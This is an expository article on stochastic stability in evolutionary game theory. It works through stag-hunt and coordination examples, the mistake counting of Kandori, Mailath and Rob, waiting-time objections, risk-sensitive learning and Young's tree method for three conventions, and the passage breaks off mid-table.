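# Stochastic Stability in Evolutionary Games: How Rare, Persistent Mistakes Select Among Equilibria

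## Stochastic stability and the ideas it rests on

Stochastic stability is a criterion in evolutionary game theory, the study of populations whose members play the same game repeatedly and adjust their behaviour. Many games have more than one equilibrium. If players keep making mistakes, the criterion selects the equilibria whose share of play over a very long run does not shrink to zero as those mistakes become extremely rare. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced it in 1990. Three years later Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, gave it the form most economists now use, in which individual players in a finite population make the mistakes.

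### A game with two conventions

In a stag hunt, two hunters each decide, without conferring, whether to go after a hare or a stag. Anyone who hunts hare catches one. A stag takes two hunters, so a lone stag hunter goes home with nothing. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, writes the value of a hare as h and each hunter's share of a stag as s, with s larger than h. With h = 3 and s = 4, a hunter's payoffs are:

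| | Other hunts hare | Other hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |
| Hunt stag | 0 | 4 |

If both hunters hunt stag, or both hunt hare, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching alone. Both equilibria are also strict, which *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) defines to mean that each player's strategy is the unique best reply to what the others do. A hunter who switches alone from stag to hare loses 1, and one who switches alone from hare to stag loses 3.

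Two standard criteria favor different equilibria here. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives both hunters more. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant because a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to choose either action expects 3 from hare and only 2 from stag. In Sandholm's notation, hare is risk-dominant whenever s is less than 2h. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter will do so with a probability above h/s, which is 3/4 with these numbers.

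Now suppose six hunters play the game with one another. Under their revision rule, at each step one hunter, chosen at random, looks at what the other five are doing and takes whichever action earns more against them on average. Stag earns more if at least four of the other five hunt stag (4/5 of 4 is 3.2), but not if only three do (3/5 of 4 is 2.4). All six therefore end up hunting hare if three or fewer start out hunting stag, and all six end up hunting stag if five or six do. If exactly four start out hunting stag, the outcome depends on who is picked first, because a hare hunter sees four stag hunters and joins them, while a stag hunter sees only three others and switches to hare.

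Once all six hunters agree, none of them switches again. Each of the two possible agreements is a convention, and the theory so far predicts only that the hunters will settle into whichever they reach first. More generally, Bergin and Lipman note that such dynamics have at least as many long-run predictions as the game has strict equilibria.

### The long run, without mistakes and with them

The six hunters' choices follow a finite Markov chain, a random process that moves among finitely many states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The state is the number of stag hunters, from 0 to 6. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once inside, and in which it can get from any state to any other. The hunters' chain has two recurrent classes, state 0 and state 6. States 1 to 5 are transient, meaning that the process eventually leaves them for good.

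*Population Games* (Blume 1995) shows that when players give best replies, the recurrent classes containing a single state are exactly the strict equilibria. Other recurrent classes can contain several states. One of Blume's examples has two recurrent classes. In the first, row and column players keep switching between two actions each in response to one another and never settle. The second is a strict equilibrium in which each side plays a third action.

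A stationary distribution μ is a probability distribution over states that one more step of the process leaves unchanged, so μ = μP, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. Every stationary distribution gives transient states probability zero. The relative weights within a recurrent class are fixed, but the total weight on each class can vary. Without mistakes, the hunters' chain therefore has infinitely many stationary distributions, which put weight θ on all-hare and 1 − θ on all-stag for any θ from 0 to 1.

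Suppose instead that a hunter who revises takes the worse action by mistake with probability ε > 0. However small ε is, a run of mistakes can now take the process from any state to any other. The whole state space is therefore one recurrent class (the chain is irreducible), so the stationary distribution is unique. From any starting state, the share of time the process spends in each state converges, with probability 1, to the probability this distribution gives that state.

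For the hunters it is easy to calculate. Their number on stag changes by at most one per step, so in the long run the process must go from k to k + 1 as often as it comes back. This gives the ratio of each state's share to its neighbour's, and multiplying the six ratios together gives the ratio between the conventions. On the way up from all-hare, the first four switches are mistakes and the last two are best replies. On the way down from all-stag, the first two are mistakes and the last four are best replies. The chances of picking one hunter or another cancel, which leaves

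μ(all stag) / μ(all hare) = ε⁴(1 − ε)² / [ε²(1 − ε)⁴] = (ε / (1 − ε))².

| Mistake rate ε | Share of time all hunt hare | Share of time all hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 0.65% |
| 0.01 | 94.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 99.4% | 0.0001% |

At ε = 0.5, each hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare, and the two conventions are equally uncommon. As mistakes become rarer, the hunters spend nearly all their time hunting hare, though all of them would be better off hunting stag. Switching from hare to stag takes four mistakes, while switching back takes only two, and when mistakes are rare this difference outweighs every other factor.

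### The definition

P⁰ denotes the process without mistakes, and P^ε denotes the process with mistake rate ε. The standard definition has three conditions. First, P^ε must be irreducible for every small positive ε. Second, each of its transition probabilities must approach the corresponding one in P⁰ as ε goes to zero. Third, for each transition that is possible under P^ε, there must be a number r ≥ 0 such that the transition's probability divided by ε^r tends to a positive, finite limit as ε goes to zero. The exponent r is the transition's resistance. Transitions that occur without mistakes have resistance zero. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its steps, which is 4 from all-hare to all-stag and 2 on the way back.

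Let μ^ε be the unique stationary distribution of P^ε. A state x is stochastically stable if

lim μ^ε(x) > 0 as ε → 0.

The limiting distribution is stationary for P⁰, so it puts no weight on transient states, and as Blume observes, either all or none of the states in a recurrent class are stochastically stable. The mistakes in effect select one of the many stationary distributions of P⁰.

Blume states that the limit exists whenever choice probabilities vary continuously with ε, but continuity is not quite enough. If the chances of leaving two conventions both go to zero while their ratio keeps swinging between large and small, the shares of time spent in each convention also keep swinging and have no limit. The requirement that probabilities behave like powers of ε rules this out.

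When mistakes are uniform, meaning their probability depends on neither the state nor the payoff lost, resistance is the number of mistakes. The definition also covers mistakes that are not equally likely. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, names uniform mistakes and the logit rule as two benchmark models. Under the logit rule, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × payoff). If ε = exp(−β), a mistake that lowers the player's payoff by c has a probability of order ε^c, so its resistance is c, which need not be a whole number. Much of the later dispute over the method concerns which model better describes real mistakes.

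The definition's order is essential: it takes the long run at a fixed mistake rate before letting that rate go to zero. Suppose the six hunters start on the stag and ε is 0.01. On average they need about 3,300 revisions to reach all-hare, and from there about 32 million to get back. At ε = 0.001, reaching all-hare takes roughly 300,000 revisions on average. Someone who fixed a horizon of 10,000 revisions and then made mistakes ever rarer would conclude that hunters stay where they start, because the chance that they have reached all-hare by then is only about 3 percent at ε = 0.001 and keeps falling as ε does. If the mistake rate is instead held fixed and time is unlimited, the starting point has no effect on the long-run outcome.

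A similar caution applies to population size. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describes a theorem by which the path of a large population stays very close to the solution of an ordinary differential equation over any finite stretch of time. That equation has a resting point at each convention, which suggests that both are permanent. The theorem cannot extend to an infinite horizon, because a process with mistakes visits every state infinitely often. The equation can therefore be right about the next hundred periods and wrong about the long-run shares. Young describes the typical history as long periods of calm under one norm, occasionally interrupted by a sudden tip into another. Stochastic stability describes how time divides between the calm periods, but not whether a tip will occur within anyone's lifetime. Blume acknowledged this limitation: "For economic analysis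 the long run may be too long."

Game theorists had already used small mistakes, called trembles, to rule out implausible equilibria, but as a device of reasoning in which a player considers what would be best if the opponent might make a mistake. Blume contrasts these trembles, which exist only in the players' heads, with the mistakes in evolutionary models, which are "real shocks to a dynamic system" and change the state of the population.

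### Foster and Young's objection to evolutionary stability

The idea began in biology. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, took aim at the evolutionarily stable strategy, the biologist John Maynard Smith's test for whether natural selection would preserve a behaviour. Imagine that everyone plays strategy x and that a small fraction δ of mutants arrives playing y. Write u(a, b) for the payoff of a against b. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y,

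u(x, (1 − δ)x + δy) > u(y, (1 − δ)x + δy)

for all sufficiently small δ. The incumbents must do better than the invaders in the mixed population that the invasion produces.

Both conventions in the stag hunt pass the test. If a fraction δ of stag hunters invades a population of hare hunters, the incumbents earn 3 and the invaders earn 4δ, so the incumbents do better if δ is below 3/4. If hare hunters invade a population of stag hunters, the incumbents earn 4(1 − δ) and the invaders earn 3, so the incumbents do better only if δ is below 1/4. The hare convention can withstand an invasion three times as large as the stag convention can, but the test does not distinguish between them because any positive margin is enough to pass.

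Foster and Young objected that this test does not capture long-run stability in a system subject to chance. The test considers one small invasion, followed by a period without shocks in which selection can remove it. If shocks keep coming, another can arrive before the last has died out, and given enough time a run of them will push in the same direction and carry the population over any margin. Both conventions can survive a small shock and neither can survive every run of shocks, so they are distinguished by how often the population gets pushed out of each. Foster and Young's concept differs for the same reason from that of an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small displacement. Both conventions are attractors, so that concept does not distinguish them either.

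Their model treats the population as continuous, so there are no individual players whose mistakes could be counted. Its state is the share of the population playing each strategy. These shares follow the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, with Brownian motion added to represent continual tiny random shocks. Imhof, who later studied equations of this type, thinks theirs was the first continuous-time replicator model based on a stochastic differential equation.

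A one-dimensional version shows how selection works in such a model. Let x be the share hunting stag. The replicator equation for the stag hunt is dx/dt = f(x), with f(x) = x(1 − x)(sx − h). Add noise of constant strength σ, and barriers that keep x between 0 and 1:

dx = f(x) dt + σ dW.

The stationary distribution has a density proportional to exp(2U(x)/σ²), where U(x) is the integral of f from 0 to x. As σ shrinks, the density concentrates where U is highest. U is zero at all-hare and (s − 2h)/12 at all-stag, so the population ends up at all-stag if s exceeds 2h and at all-hare otherwise. This is exactly the condition for risk dominance. With h = 3 and s = 4, U is −1/6 at all-stag, so the population again ends up at all-hare.

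The agreement is fragile because U adds up the strength of the pull at every point along the way. Making adjustment faster in some states than in others changes the sum, even if the equilibria and their basins of attraction stay the same. Sandholm mentions a version of the replicator equation, due to Maynard Smith, that divides the speed of change by the population's average payoff. Take h = 3 and s = 6.2, so that the stag is barely risk-dominant. Under the ordinary equation, U at all-stag is about +0.017, and the stag is selected. Under Maynard Smith's version, it is about −0.008, and the hare is selected. Populations that mostly hunt hare have lower average payoffs, so dividing by the average payoff speeds up the pull towards the hare relative to the pull towards the stag. Noise that is stronger in some states than in others can reverse the selection in the same way.

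With more than two strategies, there is usually no single function U to use, so Foster and Young drew on the theory of random perturbations developed by the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell. This theory measures how improbable it is for small noise to drive a system along a given path against its natural motion. Each path has an action, which for noise of equal strength in every direction is half the integral of |dx/dt − f(x)|² over time. The probability of a crossing from one attractor to another is roughly exp(−c/σ²), where c is the smallest action of any path between them. If ε = exp(−1/σ²), this probability is roughly ε^c, so c plays the same role as resistance in a finite chain. Young's later method, which compares trees of transitions among recurrent classes, adapts the theory to finite Markov chains. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) reports that when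 mistakes are very unlikely, one equilibrium of a coordination game will typically be played almost all the time.

Foster and Young had added noise to the population as a whole. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, like Young in 1993, added it to each player's choice instead, which removes one source of the fragility. With uniform mistakes, the resistance between two conventions depends on which action is the best reply in each state, and hardly at all on how quickly players adopt it. If the six hunters switched to their best reply only half the time they noticed it, the exponents 4 and 2 would not change.

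## Ten students and two computers: counting mistakes in a small population

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) explain their version of the method with the example of ten students in a dormitory, who each use one of two incompatible kinds of computer. When two students meet, they earn 2 each if both use the better computer, 1 each if both use the worse one, and nothing if their computers differ. Each student is equally likely to meet any of the other nine. The game has two conventions, one for each computer.

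Each period, students move towards the computer whose users earned more on average. Suppose three students use the better computer. Each of them has two fellow users among the nine others and earns 2 × 2/9, or 0.44. The other seven each have six fellow users and earn 6/9, or 0.67, so the better computer loses its users. With four users it gains more, because they earn 2 × 3/9 = 0.67 while the remaining six earn 5/9 = 0.56. So four mistakes can upset the worse convention. Upsetting the better convention takes seven, since the number of users must fall from ten to three.

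Mistakes in this sense include errors of judgement, experiments, and the arrival of newcomers who do not know the local convention (Sandholm, 1998, *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*).

### From eleven states to two

From 0 to 10 students can be on the better computer, so there are eleven states. Sandholm uses a simplification that reduces these to two. Each period, every student first switches computers by mistake with probability ε, independently of the others. Then everyone adopts whichever computer now gives the higher payoff, so every period ends in one of the two conventions, with all ten students on the same computer.

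Let p be the chance that a period takes the students from the worse convention to the better one, and q the chance of the reverse. The number of mistakes in a period has a binomial distribution, so

p = Σ C(10, k) εᵏ(1 − ε)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 4 to 10,

q = Σ C(10, k) εᵏ(1 − ε)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 7 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k students out of ten. As with the hunters, moves up and down must balance in the long run, so μ(worse) × p = μ(better) × q. Since the two shares add up to 1,

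μ(better) = p / (p + q) and μ(worse) = q / (p + q).

When ε is small, the first term of each sum outweighs the rest. That leaves p ≈ 210ε⁴ and q ≈ 120ε⁷, and therefore

μ(worse) / μ(better) = q / p ≈ (4/7)ε³.

The ratio goes to zero as ε does, so only the better convention is stochastically stable. According to the exact sums, the students use the worse computer 0.07 percent of the time when ε = 0.1 and less than a millionth of the time when ε = 0.01. The factors 210 and 120 affect these figures but not the limit, which depends only on the exponents 4 and 7.

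### The larger basin wins

The same count settles any symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria. Write the payoffs as

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | a | b |
| Play B | c | d |

with a > c and d > b. In a population of N players, let N\* be the smallest number of A-players at which A pays more. Getting from all-B to all-A takes N\* mistakes, and getting back takes N − N\* + 1. Yildiz, in *Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, states the resulting condition: A is selected if N\* < (N + 1)/2. If N\* is larger than that, B is selected, and if the two are equal, both conventions are stochastically stable. So the convention with the larger basin of attraction wins.

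As the population grows, N\*/N approaches the share of A-players at which the two actions pay the same,

x\* = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

For the students, x\* is 1/3. In general, x\* is below one half exactly when a − c > d − b, which is also the condition for A to be risk-dominant. In large populations, the selected equilibrium is therefore the risk-dominant one, as Kandori and colleagues proved. They add a corollary for games in which both actions have the same security level, meaning the least that an action can pay. In that case b = c, the condition reduces to a > d, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium is selected. This applies to the students' game because the lowest payoff from either computer is zero.

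When the security levels differ, the players can end up at the poorer equilibrium, as the six hunters did. One of Sandholm's examples has the structure of a stag hunt, with a = 5, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2, so x\* is 2/3. For ten players, reaching the efficient convention takes eight mistakes and leaving it takes three. At ε = 0.1, the chance of three or more mistakes in a period is 7 percent, so the efficient convention lasts about 14 periods on average, while the inefficient one lasts about 2.7 million. A pair earns 10 in total in the efficient equilibrium but only 4 in the selected one, which is the lowest total possible in the game.

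The restriction to large populations is needed. With ten players and a = 20, b = 0, c = 10, d = 9, action A is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, yet all-B has the larger basin. When five players choose each action, the A-players earn 80/9 on average and the B-players 86/9, because players don't meet themselves and each A-player has only four others to coordinate with. It takes six mistakes to leave all-B and five to leave all-A, so B is selected. The effect of not meeting oneself disappears as the population grows.

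As with the hunters, the speed of adjustment does not affect the count. As long as the number of users moves towards the computer that pays more, every move without a mistake takes the population towards the convention whose basin it is in. Adjustment can therefore undo mistakes, but it cannot replace any of the four mistakes needed to get from all-worse to the edge of the basin. Once the population is over the edge, adjustment completes the change without further mistakes. The argument relies on there being only two actions, so that the states lie on a line and there is only one edge to cross.

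### How long the long run is

The chance of an upset is the same in every period, so the average wait for one is 1/p in one direction and 1/q in the other. At a mistake rate of 0.1, four or more mistakes among ten students have a probability of 0.0128, which means a wait of 78 periods. Seven or more have a probability of 0.0000091, which means a wait of about 110,000. These are the figures that Kandori and colleagues give for ten players, and the binomial distribution reproduces their figures for larger groups as well:

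| Players | Mistakes to leave the worse convention | Average wait (periods) | Mistakes to leave the better convention | Average wait (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 420 | 14 | 4.6 billion |
| 40 | 14 | 54,000 | 27 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |

The waits grow exponentially with the population. In a large group, the chance that a share x of the players make a mistake in the same period is roughly exp(−N × D(x)), where

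D(x) = x ln(x/ε) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − ε)].

At ε = 0.1, D is 0.20 for x = 1/3 and 0.93 for x = 2/3. Each extra player therefore multiplies the wait to leave the worse convention by about 1.2, and the wait to leave the better one by about 2.5. Sandholm calculates that a population of 200 players on the worse convention would wait an average of 6.57 × 10¹⁸ periods to leave it, or about 200 billion years if each period lasted one second.

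A mistake rate of 0.1 is high. At 0.01, even the ten students would take half a million periods to leave the worse computer. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the prediction becomes more precise but takes longer to come true.

Kandori and colleagues raised the difficulty themselves. Their example was the QWERTY keyboard, a convention in a very large population, where history may matter more than their long-run equilibrium. Sandholm goes further and concludes that, unless the population is small and stays the same size, the relevant prediction is whichever convention the players reach first.

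Population growth makes matters worse, as he showed with Ady Pauzner. An upset is certain to happen eventually in a population of fixed size, but in a growing one its chance falls so quickly that the chances for all future periods can add up to very little. Suppose 40 students start on the worse computer, and every hundred periods one more student joins and adopts what the others use. At a mistake rate of 0.1, by the binomial calculation, they have only about a 1 percent chance of ever leaving that convention. Had the population stayed at 40, they would have left it after 54,000 periods on average.

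Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, call this horizon the "ultralong run" and reserve "long run" for the time in which a population settles into an equilibrium that still depends on where it started. They argue that the waits are so long partly because the players in these models learn too well. In their own model, players drop an action when its payoff, plus a random shock, falls short of their aspiration level, and then usually copy someone else. Because this learning is noisy, a single mutation is enough to start moving a population away from a convention, and further learning errors can carry it the rest of the way. This shortens the wait considerably, and the model sometimes selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium where uniform mistakes would select the risk-dominant one. Waits also shrink when players respond only to their neighbours, since a change can then start in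 one place and spread.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to large groups in which everyone meets everyone and nearly always picks the better action. For a dormitory, or an office of a dozen people who reconsider every week, 78 periods is an ordinary length of time.

### Rarer mistakes or more players

The theorem takes two limits, one as mistakes become rare and one as the population becomes large. The limit over time still comes first, but it is less obvious whether the order of the other two matters.

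For the students it does not. Leaving aside factors that make little difference, the binomial formulas give

μ(worse) / μ(better) ≈ [ε / (1 − ε)]^((1 − 2x\*)N).

For 40 students and ε = 0.1, this comes to 1.9 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ from the waits in the table. The expression in square brackets is below 1 as long as ε is below one half. Rarer mistakes make it smaller, and a larger population raises it to a higher power, so if x\* is below one half, either change moves the ratio toward zero. If x\* is above one half, either change selects the other convention.

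*Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm 2010) proves that this holds far more widely. The result applies to populations with two actions, where members nearly always choose the better action and mistakes that lose more payoff are at least as rare as those that lose less. Uniform mistakes and the logit rule both qualify. The long-run distribution then behaves the same way whether the mistake rate goes to zero first, the population grows first, or both happen together.

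By contrast, players who only copy one another cannot bring back an action that has died out. In a game where each action does better when it is rare, the equilibrium is a mixture. If the population grows first, it spends its time near that mixture. If mistakes become rare first, it spends its time in states where everyone does the same thing, even though those are not equilibria. Binmore and Samuelson let the population grow first in such cases, because the other order leaves the population stuck wherever an action has disappeared by accident.

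### Players who weigh risk differently

So far the players have compared average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let them care about the spread as well. A player values an uncertain payoff π at

V(π) = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λπ)],

where E stands for the average. A positive λ gives more weight to the best outcomes and describes someone who seeks risk, a negative λ gives more weight to the worst, and as λ approaches zero V approaches the ordinary average. The players still choose the action they value more and still make uniform mistakes, so the count of mistakes works as before. Only the share of A-players at which they are indifferent changes. It becomes

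x\*(λ) = (e^(λd) − e^(λb)) / [(e^(λa) − e^(λc)) + (e^(λd) − e^(λb))].

One of their examples has a = 4, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 3. Action A leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but B is the maximin action, the one with the highest worst payoff, because its payoff is never less than 2. If players maximize their average payoff, x\* is 0.6 and they settle on B. As λ rises, x\* falls, and it passes one half where e^(4λ) − e^(2λ) = e^(3λ) − 1, at a λ of about 0.28. A large population selects A above that value and B below it. A player at the cutoff values an even chance of 4 or nothing at about 2.5 rather than its average of 2, so this population reaches the better equilibrium only if its players are markedly risk-seeking.

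The students' game has no such cutoff, because x\*(λ) = 1/(2 + e^λ), which is below one half for every λ. The better computer gives a higher payoff when everyone uses it and is no riskier when they do not. Mohammadi and colleagues show that such equilibria, which they call super-dominant, are selected in large populations whatever the players' attitude to risk. They find the same pattern under the logit rule, although the cutoff in games that have one may be different.

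Ranking actions by V is the same as maximizing the average of an exponential utility function, so the result is the 1993 theorem applied to transformed payoffs. It adds to that theorem when payoffs are sums of money or points in a game, but not when they are utilities that already reflect attitudes to risk. The closer λ is to the cutoff, the larger the population may have to be before the theorem applies, which is awkward because larger populations take longer to change.

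Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, study a hundred players with payoffs a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Thirty of them seek risk (λ = 2) and prefer A when at least three players choose it. The other seventy avoid risk (λ = −0.5) and prefer A only when at least 88 do. Mixing these attitudes adds a polarized equilibrium to the two conventions, in which the thirty play A and the seventy play B.

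| Change | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|
| From all-B to the polarized state | 3 |
| From the polarized state to all-B | 28 |
| From all-A to the polarized state | 13 |
| From the polarized state to all-A | 58 |

The polarized state is easier to enter than to leave, whether the alternative is everyone playing A or everyone playing B, and this provably makes it the only stochastically stable state. All hundred players would be better off if everyone played A. The average payoff in the polarized state is 1.97, compared with 4 when everyone plays A and 2 when everyone plays B. In large populations, a polarized state can be stochastically stable only if the two groups' values of x\* differ by more than one half. The waiting-time objection is also weaker here on one side, because three mistakes among a hundred players are not unusual even at a mistake rate of 1 percent.

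Mohammadi and colleagues also ask how many players a planner would have to make risk-seeking to get everyone to choose A. They have autonomous agents in mind, whose designers can set their attitudes to risk. Suppose all hundred players start out neutral, so they prefer A once 67 players choose it, and the planner gives some of them a λ of 2. If 34 players are made risk-seeking and choose A, 33 mistakes by neutral players are enough to bring the rest to A, while 34 are needed to bring them back, so all-A is selected. With 33 or fewer risk-seeking players, all-A is not selected, however strongly those players seek risk. In a large population, the minimum is one third of the players. If the planner changes between about 4 percent and one third of them, the polarized state is selected instead, and the average payoff is lower than if nobody's attitude had changed.

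## Three conventions: Young's adaptive play and the tree method

With only two conventions, we can tell which one is selected by counting the mistakes needed to move each way. A third convention complicates the count because the route between two conventions that needs the fewest mistakes may pass through the third, and mistakes towards the third may make it easier to move between the other two. In 1993 Young proved a general theorem about Markov processes with rare mistakes that covers any number of conventions, and applied it to a learning model called adaptive play.

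### A record, a sample and a best reply

Adaptive play has a large population of players for each role in a game, such as row player and column player. Each period, two players, one drawn at random from each population, play the game once. Each player samples k of the last m plays at random, without replacement and independently of the other, and uses the frequencies in the sample as the probabilities of the opponent's actions. With probability 1 − ε the player chooses a best reply to those probabilities, and with probability ε makes a mistake and picks any action at random. The new pair of actions then enters the record of the last m plays, and the oldest pair drops out.

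The state of the process is therefore the whole record of m action pairs, in order. A convention is a record that shows the same strict equilibrium m times. Every sample from it shows only that equilibrium, so without mistakes both players play it again. As *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) points out, each player plays only once in this setting, so nobody has a reputation to protect or a reason to influence later play.

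The students in the dormitory all responded to the same information. In adaptive play, two players can draw different samples from the same record, and without this they may never reach a convention at all. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, illustrates the problem with a game in which two people meet and each can yield or go first (row's payoff is listed first):

| | Column yields | Column goes |
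|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0, 0 | 1, √2 |
| Row goes | √2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best reply is to yield if opponents go more than 58.6 percent of the time, and to go otherwise. Suppose the record holds three plays. In the oldest both players yielded, and in the next two both went. If k = 3, each player sees that opponents went two times out of three, so both yield. The next pair also yields, and then both players go in each of the following two plays. This cycle repeats forever, so the players never coordinate. The irrational payoff √2 rules out ties, which could otherwise let the two players choose differently.

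If each player instead sees only two of the three plays, a player who draws the two in which everyone went will yield, and a player who draws one in which everyone went and one in which everyone yielded will go. The players coordinate if they draw different kinds of sample, which happens with probability 4/9. The next pair then repeats the successful play with probability 2/3. After two such successes, any sample leads players to repeat that play, so the convention is complete one period later. From this starting record, the players therefore have an 8/27 chance of escaping the cycle straight away, and they get further chances if they fail.

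### Games that cannot trap the players

Partial sampling helps only if best replies can lead to an equilibrium. Khan (2021) defines a game as weakly acyclic if there is a best-response path to a strict Nash equilibrium from every outcome that is not one already. On such a path, one player at a time switches to a best reply. The game may contain cycles, as long as there is also a way out of them. Sandholm describes a looser version, in which each switch must be profitable but need not be the best available. Games with this property include potential games, in which one function tracks every player's gain from switching, and games that players can solve by ruling out dominated strategies.

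In a weakly acyclic game, adaptive play without mistakes reaches a convention from any record if players sample a small enough part of it. Suppose every player draws the same k plays for k periods in a row. Each player's best reply then stays the same, so the record ends with a run of k identical plays. If the repeated play is a strict equilibrium, later players can keep sampling from the run until it fills the record.

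If they are not, there is a best-response path to follow. To take its first step, the players in the role that should switch draw the new run, while those in the other role draw the old sample again and repeat the old action. After k periods the record ends with a second run, one step further along the path. Let L be the largest number of steps that the shortest path can require from any outcome. The original sample, the first run and the L later runs all fit in the record if

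k ≤ m / (L + 2).

Whatever the current record, the probability of reaching a convention within a fixed number of periods is therefore at least some positive number p. As Bokrantz notes, the probability of not reaching one after r blocks of that length is at most (1 − p)^r, which goes to zero as r grows.

In a two-player game where each player's best reply is to match the other, L is 1, so sampling at most a third of the record is enough. The bound is stricter than necessary in coordination games with two actions, where any sample smaller than the full record is enough. Weak acyclicity is harder to relax. Bokrantz describes one of Young's two-player games in which play can cycle forever through twelve best replies, even though a strict equilibrium exists.

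This class of games is also useful for studying other revision rules. Khan shows that conventions also form in weakly acyclic games when players follow any of a broad family of rules he calls responsive. Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) study the class in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* because it suits engineering problems in which many controllers must cooperate. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) proves, under a further stability condition, that the stochastically stable states are pure Nash equilibria even when players have only noisy measurements of their payoffs.

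### Trees of transitions

The tree method determines how a process with mistakes divides its time among its recurrent classes. It uses a graph with a point for each recurrent class and an arrow from each point to every other. The weight of each arrow is the smallest resistance of any path from the first class to the second. A tree with root i, or i-tree, is a set of arrows in which every point except i has exactly one arrow leaving it, and following the arrows from any point leads to i. The resistance of a tree is the sum of its weights, and the stochastic potential of i is the smallest resistance of any i-tree. By Young's theorem, as restated in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), a state is stochastically stable exactly when it belongs to a recurrent class with the least stochastic potential.

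Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, works through a case with three norms for who controls property in a marriage. The partners get the payoffs below if they name the same norm, and nothing otherwise.

| Norm | Payoff to women | Payoff to men |
|---|---|---|
| Women own the property | 5 | 1 |
| Both own it jointly | 3 | 3 |
| Men own the property | 1 | 5 |

Suppose men own the property, and a share p of the men in a woman's sample mistakenly propose that women should own it. If she agrees with them she can expect 5p, and if she follows the norm she can expect 1 − p. She switches once p reaches 1/6. The same calculation for men gives 5/6, and the cheaper of the two routes sets the resistance. Calculated this way, as shares of the sample, the resistances are:

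| From | To women own | To joint | To men own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women own | – | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Joint | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
| Men own | 1/6 | 1/4 | – |

Three conventions allow nine trees, three for each root. The tree of least resistance for joint ownership goes from one kind of sole ownership to the other and from there to joint ownership, with a total resistance of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. For either kind of sole ownership, the least total is 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24. Joint ownership has the lower total, so it is stochastically stable. Under sole ownership, one side gets so little that it will try something else after only a few mistakes by the other side.

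By Young's calculation, joint ownership is selected as long as it gives each partner more than √5, or about 2.24. It can therefore be selected even when it is less productive than sole ownership, with a combined payoff for the couple of as little as 4.5, compared with 6 under sole ownership.

### Why trees give the long-run shares

The theorem rests on an exact formula for the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, which holds whether mistakes are rare or not. For a chain with three states, write p₁₂ for the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2, and so on. Multiply the probabilities along each tree and add up the products for each root:

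w₁ = p₂₁p₃₁ + p₃₂p₂₁ + p₂₃p₃₁

w₂ = p₁₂p₃₂ + p₃₁p₁₂ + p₁₃p₃₂

w₃ = p₁₃p₂₃ + p₂₁p₁₃ + p₁₂p₂₃

The long-run share of state i is then w_i / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

To check this, it is enough to show that the flow out of each state equals the flow into it. For state 1 this means

w₁(p₁₂ + p₁₃) = w₂p₂₁ + w₃p₃₁.

Multiplying out gives the same six products on each side, for a reason that applies to chains of any size. Adding an arrow out of state 1 to a 1-tree creates a picture with one loop, which passes through state 1. Adding an arrow into state 1 to a tree rooted where that arrow starts does the same. Each such picture arises exactly once in each way, so the two sums are equal.

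The property norms show what happens when mistakes are rare. With a sample of 24, the resistances become 4, 6 and 9 mistakes. Treating the three norms as the only states, and each transition probability as exactly ε raised to its resistance, gives

w(joint) = 2ε¹⁰ + ε¹²

w(women own) = w(men own) = 2ε¹³ + ε¹⁵.

At ε = 0.1, the process already spends 99.8 percent of its time at joint ownership. As ε falls, the outcome depends increasingly on the smallest exponent in each convention's sum, which is that convention's stochastic potential.

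The real chain has far more than three states, so the formula must be applied to the full set of records. Each product is of order ε^r, where r is the resistance of a tree that spans every record, and the roots with the least r keep a positive share of the long-run probability as ε approaches zero. The trees can then be reduced to recurrent classes, because the process can move without a mistake from any record outside those classes into one of them, and between any two records in the same class. Only paths between classes require mistakes. Two such paths can't save mistakes by sharing part of a route, because the process can go from their meeting point to some recurrent class without a mistake. The tree can therefore be rearranged into separate paths without raising its total resistance.

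### A convention that wins because of a third

In the next game, the tree method gives a different result from what comparing conventions in pairs would suggest. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only the row player's payoffs.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
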